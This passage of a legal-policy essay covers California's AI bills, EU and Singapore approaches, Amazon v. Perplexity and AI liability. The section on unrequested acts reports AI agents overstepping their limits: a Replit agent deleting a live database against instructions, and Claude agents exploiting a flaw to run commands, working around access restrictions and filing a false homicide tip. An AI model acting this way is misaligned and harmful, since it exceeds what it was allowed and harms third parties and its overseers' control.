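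The alliance had a better point about the word "primarily". Most of an employer's duties depend on it, but SB 947 does not define it. An employer might reasonably take it to mean more than half of the reasons for a decision or, as in New York's rule, more than any other single reason. Managers rarely give numerical weights to their reasons for dismissing someone, so even a precise formula would be hard to apply. The privacy agency had considered a similar test, based on whether the software's output was a "key factor", but replaced it with one based on whether a person was properly involved.

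California improved on New York in one respect. Once the authorities show that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer that kept no record of its reasons would struggle to prove either, so staying silent would protect it less than in New York.

But somebody has to discover that the system was used. The employer sends a notice only if it believes that it relied primarily on the software, so a dismissed worker who receives nothing may not know that software was involved. Legislators also removed a provision that would have let workers sue, according to the successive versions summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). That leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which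 the employer pays even if the fault was in software it bought from someone else.

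## California's attempt to define agentic AI

SB 947 covers programs that produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, which an employer then acts on. An AI agent may never produce such an output, because it books a flight or edits a database itself. In 2026 Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, tried to define "agentic artificial intelligence" in state law with a bill, SB 1106, which failed in August. By then the definition had four versions, all written within a few weeks, and each misclassifies some fairly ordinary product or leaves its status unclear.

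### A bill that changed its subject

*SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, gives the bill's subject as agentic AI and lists a Senate vote of 39 to 0. The Senate had not approved a definition of agentic AI, because the bill was still titled "Data brokers" when senators voted on 19 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026). That version would have given companies that trade in personal information 30 days instead of 45 to act on requests to delete it. Mahoney (2026) had described it to the board of the state's privacy agency in April, in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*.

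Cabaldon replaced the bill's whole text on 11 June, after it had reached the Assembly, the legislature's lower house. The privacy committee then swapped his definition for a new one he supplied and approved the bill 12 to 0. On 5 August the Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state, put SB 1106 on its "suspense file", and on 13 August it held the bill there, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), which gives no reason. None of the definitions has received more support than the privacy committee's vote, and neither full chamber has voted on one.

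CalMatters' *SB 1106* (2026) lists no action on the bill after 13 August, when the committee held it, and the legislature finished its session on 31 August. Cabaldon would now have to start again with a new bill. According to WilmerHale, the data-broker change that he dropped became law through a different bill, AB 883.

No other California bill appears to have enacted the definition. The closest is SB 1159, also by Cabaldon, which the governor signed on 30 September. It establishes that "autonomous agents" are not "persons" who can request public records or comment on proposed regulations. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text, which defines artificial intelligence but not autonomous agents. This omission should cause little trouble because the bill also excludes AI systems and robots, so a court will rarely need to decide which category applies.

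SB 1159 also lets people use agents to deal with the government, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Legislators were worried about software that files thousands of records requests, and they could limit that directly without deciding what an agent is. Most of the other AI bills that passed in 2026 apply to people in particular roles. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists employers, advertisers, large online platforms, healthcare providers and chatbot providers, among others. An employer that uses an agent to dismiss staff may therefore have duties under SB 947 even though California has no definition of an agent.

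As of early December 2026, other governments do not appear to have enacted a definition either. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) described agentic AI in October 2025 as only starting to emerge as a topic in state legislatures. An Illinois bill would have required businesses to notify consumers who might mistake "a chatbot or AI agent" for a human representative, but it failed, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that SB 1106 would be the first state or federal law to define agentic AI.

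That is probably right about the term, though American law has had a related one for decades. A model law on electronic contracts, which California adopted in 1999, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means, intelligent or not, that somebody uses to initiate an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it.

### Why a definition with few duties still mattered

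SB 1106 would have required very little. The state's Department of Technology would have had to include agents in the annual inventory it already compiles of high-risk decision software in state agencies. The Office of Emergency Services would have had to consider agents when recommending changes after analysing AI threats to critical infrastructure. The bill would also have added the definition to a training-data disclosure law, without changing what developers must disclose. It gave private companies no new duties, which probably explains why nobody registered opposition.

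By Schuett's reasoning, an overly broad definition would have done little harm here. But legislators reuse definitions, as the committee's staff pointed out, so a definition written for an inventory could later be used to decide who needs a licence. California's definition of AI took effect in January 2025, and eighteen months later it was in 13 sections of the state's codes.

The staff concluded that an umbrella term should be "both simple and broad". It should be simple so that a company can tell whether a law applies to it without answering "highly technical questions about system design", and broad because a later statute can narrow a wide term more easily than it can widen a narrow one. For instance, a later law could apply only to a "covered AI system" and define that phrase strictly. This is good advice as long as later legislators do narrow the term, because if they ban the whole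 category or require a permit for it, they will cover systems that nobody had in mind in 2026.

### The four versions

All four build on the idea of a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its own initiative, but they set different conditions:

- Cabaldon's June text covers "stochastic artificial intelligence" that can do all of three things. It must be able to work towards a multistep or abstract objective by breaking it into tasks or delegating them, carry out actions such as running code or making purchases, and leave the network or shell of the system or its user. (A shell is a program that passes commands to a computer's operating system.)
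- Cabaldon's July text covers an AI system that can pursue such goals by breaking them up or delegating them, adjust its behaviour according to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and "act in the world". Running code and making purchases are now only examples of acting.
- The committee staff's suggestion covers a system of "one or more agents" that can break down tasks, adapt to changing conditions, and choose, direct or carry out actions towards complex objectives. The system may do this "autonomously or semi-autonomously".
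- The Center for AI and Digital Policy's proposal covers AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents" that does any one of three things: pursues a defined goal with little or no human intervention, breaks up or delegates multistep objectives, or carries out actions for a user.

The staff offered their wording only as language that "one could imagine adopting". The committee adopted Cabaldon's July text.

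### What was wrong with the June text

Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff called the June definition "neither simple nor broad" and relied on three objections from the Center.

One of the Center's objections was to the word "stochastic". A stochastic system involves chance, so it can respond differently to the same request. Large language models are usually stochastic because the software picks each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates. The Center objected that the word describes today's architecture, while companies are already exploring systems that combine language models with older, more predictable methods. Such a system could be just as dangerous but fall outside the law. A regulator would also have to establish how stochastic a system was before enforcing the law.

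The Center understated its objection. An operator can largely remove the randomness from an existing language model by setting it to always choose the most likely text. The maker could then argue that the agent was no longer stochastic, even if it kept the same tools and passwords, did much the same work, and raised much the same concerns.

The Center also objected that a system had to meet all three conditions. An agent that carries out tasks by itself would be outside the definition if it could not also leave its network. The staff's own example of the dangers was an agent made by the company Replit. In July 2025 it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives while a software engineer, Jason Lemkin, was testing it, although he had told it to make no changes. An agent confined to a hospital's internal network could destroy patient records in the same way, and the definition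 would not cover it.

The Center's remaining objection was that the references to purchases, password-protected accounts and leaving a network will become outdated. This is a fair objection to leaving a network, because the June text makes it a requirement. The objection is much weaker for purchases and accounts, which appear in a list that begins with "controlling or executing actions or tasks". That phrase would cover anything new that agents become able to do, so the specific items are unnecessary but would not exclude anything.

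The June text's definition is also circular, a fault the Center did not raise. A system may meet the three conditions "alone or in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence". Suppose one program plans, another makes payments, and only a third can reach the internet. None of them is agentic AI alone. Each would qualify by working with the others only if they already counted as agentic AI, and they have the same problem. The drafters presumably meant to cover such a group.

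### What the July text left unresolved

The July text dropped "stochastic" and no longer required a system to leave its network. Its list of examples ends with "operating outside its own", with the final noun missing. Going by the June text, the missing word is probably "network" or "shell", though "environment" would also make sense. The same unfinished phrase appears in all three statutes the bill would have amended. The omission would probably matter little, since the phrase is only one example of acting in the world, but it suggests that somebody wrote the replacement quickly.

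The reference to consent is a more serious problem. Many agents ask before they spend money. If a shopping agent always waits for the user to click "confirm", its maker could argue that it isn't agentic AI because it waits for consent. The definition would then depend partly on a human-role test, and adding a button is an even cheaper way around such a test than putting an employee in the driver's seat. The July text defines agentic AI by what a system "can" do, so it should still cover an agent whose user can turn the confirmations off. A maker that removed that option would have a better argument, even if most users clicked "confirm" without reading.

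The July text also excludes a system that only answers a user's direct requests "and lacks network egress or shell access". Network egress means the ability to send data out of a network. A system must meet both conditions to qualify. A chatbot that answers one question at a time but can search the web fails the second condition, so this exclusion does not apply to it.

An online chatbot falls outside the exclusion, but it must still meet the main definition to count as agentic AI. The exclusion therefore has almost no effect, because a system that only responds to direct prompts does not pursue goals independently and would be outside the definition anyway. Deleting the exclusion would have been safer. Courts tend to assume that every clause in a statute has some effect, so a judge might infer that legislators who excluded only offline chatbots meant to cover online ones.

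### Testing the definitions on four systems

This table uses particular products to show the differences. The chatbot searches the web and answers questions. The coding agent writes, runs and corrects programs for hours in a sealed sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to anything outside it. The script logs in to a bank account on the first of each month and pays the same bills. In the shopping group, one agent looks for products, another compares them and a third pays.

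| System | June text | July text | Staff's suggestion | Center's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Unclear: it depends on how far the chatbot plans its searches | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear, for the same reason | Outside, unless several agents share the search |
| Coding agent in a sealed sandbox | Outside, because it cannot leave | Probably inside, because it runs code | Inside | Outside, unless it is several agents |
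| Fixed script that pays bills | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Group of agents that shops for a user | Probably inside, but the wording is circular | Inside, unless it has to wait for consent | Inside | Inside |

Cabaldon said the state needed to tell AI systems apart by their "levels of authority, capabilities, and risks". For that purpose, the category should clearly include the shopping group, but it should probably exclude the chatbot, because the chatbot reads web pages but doesn't change them.

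The script should also fall outside the category, even though it can spend money, because a person has decided in advance everything it will do. All four definitions correctly exclude it because they cover only AI, which under California law must "infer from the input it receives" how to produce its outputs, and the script doesn't infer anything. It would, however, count as an electronic agent under the 1999 law, whose only test is whether a person reviewed the action.

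The coding agent is harder to classify. While its sandbox stays sealed, it can damage only its own work. But somebody could connect it to a live system by changing a setting, so an inventory of the state's agents would be more useful if it already included this one. The June text excludes the agent until an administrator gives it internet access, and the Department of Technology might not hear about that change. The July text probably covers the agent because it lists "executing code" as a way to act in the world, although it is odd to count a sealed sandbox as the world.

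The June and July texts and the staff's suggestion don't settle whether a chatbot that runs searches is agentic, because "multistep" and "complex" are matters of degree. A simple chatbot runs one search and summarises the results. A more advanced one might divide a question into parts, run twenty searches and change its plan when the early results are poor. It has then broken a goal into tasks, adjusted its behaviour and used an external tool. The two may look the same to the user, and one company may offer both under one name.

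The Center's proposal fails in a different way, because it covers only systems with "multiple coordinated AI agents." Such a system has to meet just one of the three conditions, as the Center thought it should. But a single agent that did all the shopping with the same credit card would be outside the definition. The number of agents is a poor proxy for risk, and developers can often change it without changing what the product does.

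The staff's suggested definition does best in the table, but partly because it is so broad. A self-driving taxi divides a journey into manoeuvres, adapts to traffic and acts to reach a destination, so it is arguably agentic AI under both the staff's wording and the July text. Including it in an inventory would do no harm. But if a later statute used the same definition and required, for example, a licence for every agent, Waymo would need one in addition to its permits for autonomous vehicles.

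### The European Union's answer: no separate category

The EU has not tried to define agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that people use the term for different kinds of product and that the boundary between agents and other AI is still blurry. But the Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" sufficient. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, and it is normally an AI system because it has an interface through which people use it.

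The rules for those two categories therefore apply to agents. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and the European Commission says that complying may require safeguards in an agent's design. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. Agents that count as high-risk systems will face further requirements from December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it is subject to the duties for models with "systemic risk".

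This approach avoids most of the disputes in the table. The chatbot, the coding agent and the shopping group are all AI systems, however many steps they take or agents they contain, so nobody has to decide when a chatbot that searches the web becomes an agent.

Critics reply that a definition can cover agents even if the duties that come with it don't suit them. The Future Society, a policy group, argued in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025) that the AI Act applies to agents but that its drafters did not have them in mind. It wanted clearer responsibilities for the companies that make the models, build the agents and deploy them.

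The difficulty is greatest for high-risk systems. For most software, that status depends on whether the maker intends it for a use on the Act's list, such as hiring or credit scoring. A general-purpose agent may have no single intended use. A small business could buy an agent to answer email and later tell it to rank job applicants. Under the Act, a business that changes a system's purpose like this can take on the maker's duties, even though it may know very little about how the agent works. The shopping group would normally not be high-risk, despite its access to a user's money, because shopping is not on the list.

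The critics are right that a list of uses is an awkward way to regulate a product that can be put to almost any use, but the EU could regulate agents without defining them. Legislators could add uses to the list, including control of someone's payment account, and apply the duties to any AI system with that control. They would need a definition only if they wanted duties for agents in general, such as keeping a log of every action. The Commission calls its view preliminary, and its AI Office has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents.

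### One agent or several

California largely copied its 2024 definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In February 2026, the OECD published a study of academic definitions, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes as distinguishing "AI agents" from "agentic AI". AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up work and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little human supervision.

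Cabaldon treated the terms as synonyms, describing his bill as covering "agentic artificial intelligence systems, also known as AI agents". The staff's "one or more agents" covers both of the OECD's meanings, while the Center's "multiple coordinated AI agents" covers only the second. The Center left out the single shopping agent because it followed the OECD's usage closely.

The distinction is somewhat useful for describing technology, because groups of agents can fail in ways that a single agent cannot, for instance when one passes a mistake to the next and none checks it. But the OECD was summarising how researchers use the terms, not drafting a statute. One agent running for a week with access to a company's bank account deserves more attention than three agents working on a low-risk task. The Commission also notes that the relation between the two terms is still changing, which is a good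 reason not to make a legal duty depend on the distinction.

### Singapore's guidance

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use agents. The framework says there is no agreed definition of an agent. It describes the features agents usually have, such as planning and acting over several steps towards a goal that a user has set, and then recommends what organisations should do about them.

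Under the framework, an organisation should limit the risk before it deploys an agent, mainly by restricting which tools and systems the agent can reach and how much it can do by itself. People must remain meaningfully accountable, which includes deciding where the agent has to stop for approval, such as before making a payment or permanently deleting data. The framework also recommends technical controls, such as testing and monitoring, and giving users the information they need to use agents responsibly.

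Two of these questions, what an agent can reach and how much it can do by itself, would sort the four systems better than any of the Californian texts. The sealed coding agent can do a lot by itself but can reach almost nothing. The shopping group can reach a bank account, though it can do less by itself if it must ask before paying. An organisation can respond differently to each combination.

Singapore can use a loose description of agents because a company faces no penalty for misjudging whether it has one. A cautious company can follow the framework for a borderline chatbot at little cost. If a company could be fined based on the same description, its lawyers would want to know exactly how many planning steps make a system an agent.

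### Scales of autonomy

Several researchers would replace the yes-or-no question with a scale, much as the SAE levels did for cars. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), propose five levels based on the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps when asked.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
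3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent takes the lead.
4. As an approver, the user responds only when the agent gets stuck or reaches a step that needs permission.
5. As an observer, the user can watch and stop the agent but is not otherwise involved.

A shopping agent that asks before each payment would be at the approver level, and one that buys without asking would be at the observer level. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can have a low autonomy level if its developer makes it consult the user constantly. They suggest an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate.

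In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system separately on its autonomy, its power to affect its environment, the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can handle, because they do not think autonomy is enough on its own. The sealed coding agent would score high for autonomy and low for its effect on the outside world. A regulator could use these ratings to require more of agents that score high on both autonomy and outside effect. The drawback is that a company and a regulator could disagree about any of the four ratings.

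A scale would help with the chatbot, because a legislature could give light duties to systems that do a little planning and heavier ones to those that do a lot. But someone must still decide where each duty begins, and developers will have the same reason to stay just below that point as carmakers have to stay below Level 3. Levels based on the user's role are especially easy to change. A developer could turn the user from an observer into an approver by adding a confirmation screen, and the user could reverse this by telling the agent to stop asking. A certificate would therefore need to cover the settings users can change as well as the agent's settings at sale.

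## Who is acting when an AI agent acts

No government appears to have enacted a definition of agentic AI, but people already use agents to shop and log in to websites, and courts have to decide whose acts these are. Since 1999, American contract law has treated simpler programs as tools, so the person using the program makes the deal. In August 2026 a federal appeals court took much the same approach to an AI agent that shops on Amazon. This approach is harder to apply when an agent does something nobody asked for.

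### Electronic agents in contract law

The contract rule comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. California's definition of an "electronic agent", taken from UETA, requires the program to be "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", without "review or action by an individual".

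Congress put nearly the same definition into the E-SIGN Act of 2000. Under that act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

Under UETA, if a carmaker's computer orders parts when stocks fall to a set level and a supplier's computer accepts the order, the two companies have a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the computers did. Neither company can avoid the contract by arguing that no human intended this particular deal, because the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

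The definition of an electronic agent is so broad that it includes an online bookshop's checkout page. This does no harm, because the main consequence of including the page is that contracts made through it are valid.

Lawyers normally use "agent" for a person who acts on someone else's behalf, and a human agent who exceeds their authority does not always bind the employer. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act does not apply that rule to programs. Its drafters considered an electronic agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own" and assumed that it could work only within its "preset programming". But they also thought programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

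They also assumed that whoever uses the program sets its rules, and this assumption now matters more. In their example, the carmaker does both, so they did not have to choose between "the person operating or programing the machine". Someone who shops with an AI agent uses a program that another company wrote and may still be running on its own servers.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy ten boxes of printer paper and it orders 100. UETA lets a person cancel a mistaken order only if the person made the mistake while dealing with the seller's electronic agent and the seller gave no chance to correct it. When the buyer's own agent makes the mistake, the ordinary law of mistake applies. The buyer would usually have to show that the seller had reason to notice the error, and an office supplier may see nothing odd about an order for 100 boxes. So the buyer probably has to pay, and can try to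 recover the money from the agent's maker, whose terms of service may well rule that out.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, it works in a loop:

1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of what the browser is showing.
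2. It sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse it and send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The user's browser carries out the instructions and exchanges data with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to send an identifying "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute. The CFAA is a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it. It applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

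Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could withdraw Power Ventures' permission to enter its site, even though users had willingly shared their passwords with the company (Mondaq). On 9 March 2026 a trial judge in San Francisco found that Amazon was likely to win on similar grounds, because Perplexity needed Amazon's permission regardless of what users had agreed to (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)).

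The judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case. It barred Perplexity's agents from entering the protected areas of Amazon's store (Law360, *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

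### The user accesses Amazon

On 4 August a Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The judges began with the word "whoever", which means a person. They concluded that the Assistant, "however advanced", is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Assistant therefore could not break the law itself, and the court had to decide which person was using it to access Amazon. To "access" a computer is to enter it. The judges held that the user had entered Amazon's computers, because the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, was communicating with Amazon.

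Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity's servers directed how the Assistant navigated the site, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) contrasts this with Perplexity's comparison of the Assistant to ordinary browser features, such as address autofill. Amazon's description seems closer to the facts. Autofill does not select which page to visit next. When a Comet user asks for toilet paper, the user sets the goal, but Perplexity's software selects most of the steps.

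The court answered that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because "it relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers" (quoted in the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The Assistant's reliance on the user helps Perplexity, since the Assistant went to Amazon only because a user sent it. But its reliance on Perplexity's servers is Amazon's own argument, so dependence on the user cannot have settled the case alone. According to Ropes & Gray, the decisive fact was that Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon's.

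The judges used the same fact to deal with earlier cases. They said the court in *Power Ventures* had concentrated on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook. They thought Comet was closer to the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does much more than that extension did, but in both cases the company's servers did not access the website.

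The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. It feared that Amazon's reading could "expose users themselves to criminal liability" for using an AI browser. This is an odd reason to name the user as the one who accesses Amazon. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring the same claims against Perplexity's users. The court did not answer that because it did not decide whether the access was authorised. It noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a user who sends an agent there may at least be breaking a contract.

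The ruling is less convincing on the Californian statute. The judges read it as focusing on "the person accessing or causing the access", and a company whose servers choose each step on a website is arguably causing the access. The judges nevertheless reached the same result as under federal law.

Even so, the outcome is sensible for an ordinary shopping trip. The user wanted to visit Amazon, had an account there and got what they asked for. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, agrees that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

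### What the court left open

The judges ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far, so the case continued in the trial court. They wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (claims for harm, such as negligence). ZwillGen points out that they also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might be the one accessing a website.

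Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The most practical uncertainty concerns agents that don't run on the user's device. Perplexity could offer the same Assistant in a browser on its own servers, where the user would type the same request and receive the same product. But Perplexity's computers would then be communicating with Amazon, and the court's main reason for ruling in Perplexity's favour would no longer apply. Ropes & Gray advises developers that products are less likely to raise problems under the CFAA if the user's device stays the point of contact.

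The browser's location is therefore a proxy for who controls the agent. The two are somewhat related, because people can watch a browser on their own screen and close it. But a developer can move the browser from one place to the other without changing who decides what the agent does, and Amazon would see little difference.

### When nobody asked for the act

In the Amazon case, the user had asked for everything that mattered. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes agents that went further than anyone had asked. While Anthropic was testing and using its Claude models, the agents exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to American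 government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia through an online form on 18 July. The model's assignment was to generate and perform "example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

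Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached investigators, but that Anthropic did not notify the police until 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

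Part of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning still applies here. Like the Assistant, Claude is not a person, so any legal responsibility must belong to someone else. That party is easier to identify in this case because Anthropic was both the developer and the user.

The judges could treat the Assistant's visit to Amazon as the user's because the user had asked for it. That reasoning no longer fits Claude's case. Anthropic's staff gave Claude a general assignment, and the model itself chose the task, the form and the lie. Like the Assistant, Claude could not have started without human direction, but that direction does not show that anybody meant to send the police a false tip.

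This matters because the CFAA applies only to intentional access. The tip itself probably raises no problem, since the form was open to the public, but running commands on someone else's server might. Similar questions arose in July, after agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during security tests. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported a general view that the companies had probably not violated the CFAA, partly because no human had decided to break in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, in Anthropic's cases, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access.

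If a tool cannot form an intention and the person behind it had none, nobody has broken the law. That is probably right for a crime, at least the first time. A company that keeps running an agent after seeing it break into systems would find it harder to deny intending the next break-in.

Contract law treats intention differently. If Claude had ordered a sofa during the same test, UETA's drafters would have found the intention in Anthropic's decision to program the model and let it run. The difference is reasonable, because a shop needs to be able to rely on the orders it receives, while a hacking law punishes people for what they meant to do.

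A negligence claim would avoid the question of whether Claude acted on its own, because a court would ask whether Anthropic's staff were careless. They gave the model access to live websites chosen at random, did not forbid it to submit forms, and took months to find and report the result. In Philadelphia the claim would probably fail because the tip went to a spam folder and seems to have done little harm. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

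### California's ban on one defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law uses California's ordinary definition of AI, which covers systems with any degree of autonomy, so nobody has to decide whether a product is agentic or how many steps it plans. Adding a confirmation button doesn't take a product outside the definition. A simple script that infers nothing is outside it, but the script's owner would struggle to claim that it acted autonomously.

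AB 316 removes a defence without creating liability. The victim must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm tells an agent to tidy its storage, and the agent deletes a client's only tax records. The client sues the firm and the developer. Neither can defend itself by arguing that the agent made the decision. The firm can argue that it had no reason to expect a deletion, and the developer can reply that the firm gave the agent an administrator's password for a job that did not need one. The jury can divide the fault between them, as the jury in Miami did between Tesla and the driver.

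The law forbids a company from arguing that "the agent did this by itself," but allows the similar argument that "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this." To make the second argument, the company at least has to discuss what it tested and what it knew, and the argument becomes weaker with each published incident.

AB 316 would not have helped Amazon, because Perplexity argued that the Assistant was a tool in the hands of its user and never claimed that it had acted autonomously. The law prevents companies from blaming the machine but still allows them to argue that the customer was responsible.

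### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace a 1985 directive, makes it harder to blame the customer. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. Free, open-source software developed outside a business is exempt from the directive.

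A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it goes on sale. An agent's unexpected behaviour can therefore be evidence of a defect, whether or not the user asked for the act. A user's own carelessness can reduce the compensation.

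The company that sells the agent counts as its manufacturer. If the fault lies in an AI model that the seller bought from another company, the victim can claim against the model's maker too. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control, so a company cannot avoid liability by showing that the agent was safe when it went on sale.

Victims normally have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is on the company's servers. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult, provided the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

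The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers, which excludes much of what today's agents are likely to do wrong:

| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Changes the settings of a medical device at home and injures the patient | Yes |
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, at least for the cost of recovering them |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No, because the company uses the data for its business |
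| Books €2,000 of flights that nobody wanted | No, because the loss is only financial |

Victims in the cases in the last two rows have to rely on contracts and national negligence law. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove.

Manufacturers also keep a defence that could make an agent's autonomy relevant again. They are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. An agent's maker might argue that no existing test would have revealed what the agent would do. The defence should fail if researchers already knew that agents of this kind exceed their instructions, even if nobody could have predicted the particular act.

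## Frontier models: defining a category by computing power

Product liability applies after a product has harmed someone. Legislators wrote frontier-model laws to make developers look for the worst dangers, such as a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, before anyone gets hurt. Some duties begin before a model's release, so a company needs to know early whether its model counts as a frontier model. In Europe and America, that depends mainly on the amount of computing used to train it.

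### Why legislators count operations

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer, such as a multiplication. The usual American threshold is 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), which is a total for all of training, not a speed. Even specialists confuse the two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of California's frontier-model bill, both describe FLOP as operations "per second".

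A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40% of that during training. At that rate, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the threshold were instead 10^26 operations per second, a developer would need about 100 billion such chips running at once at full speed.

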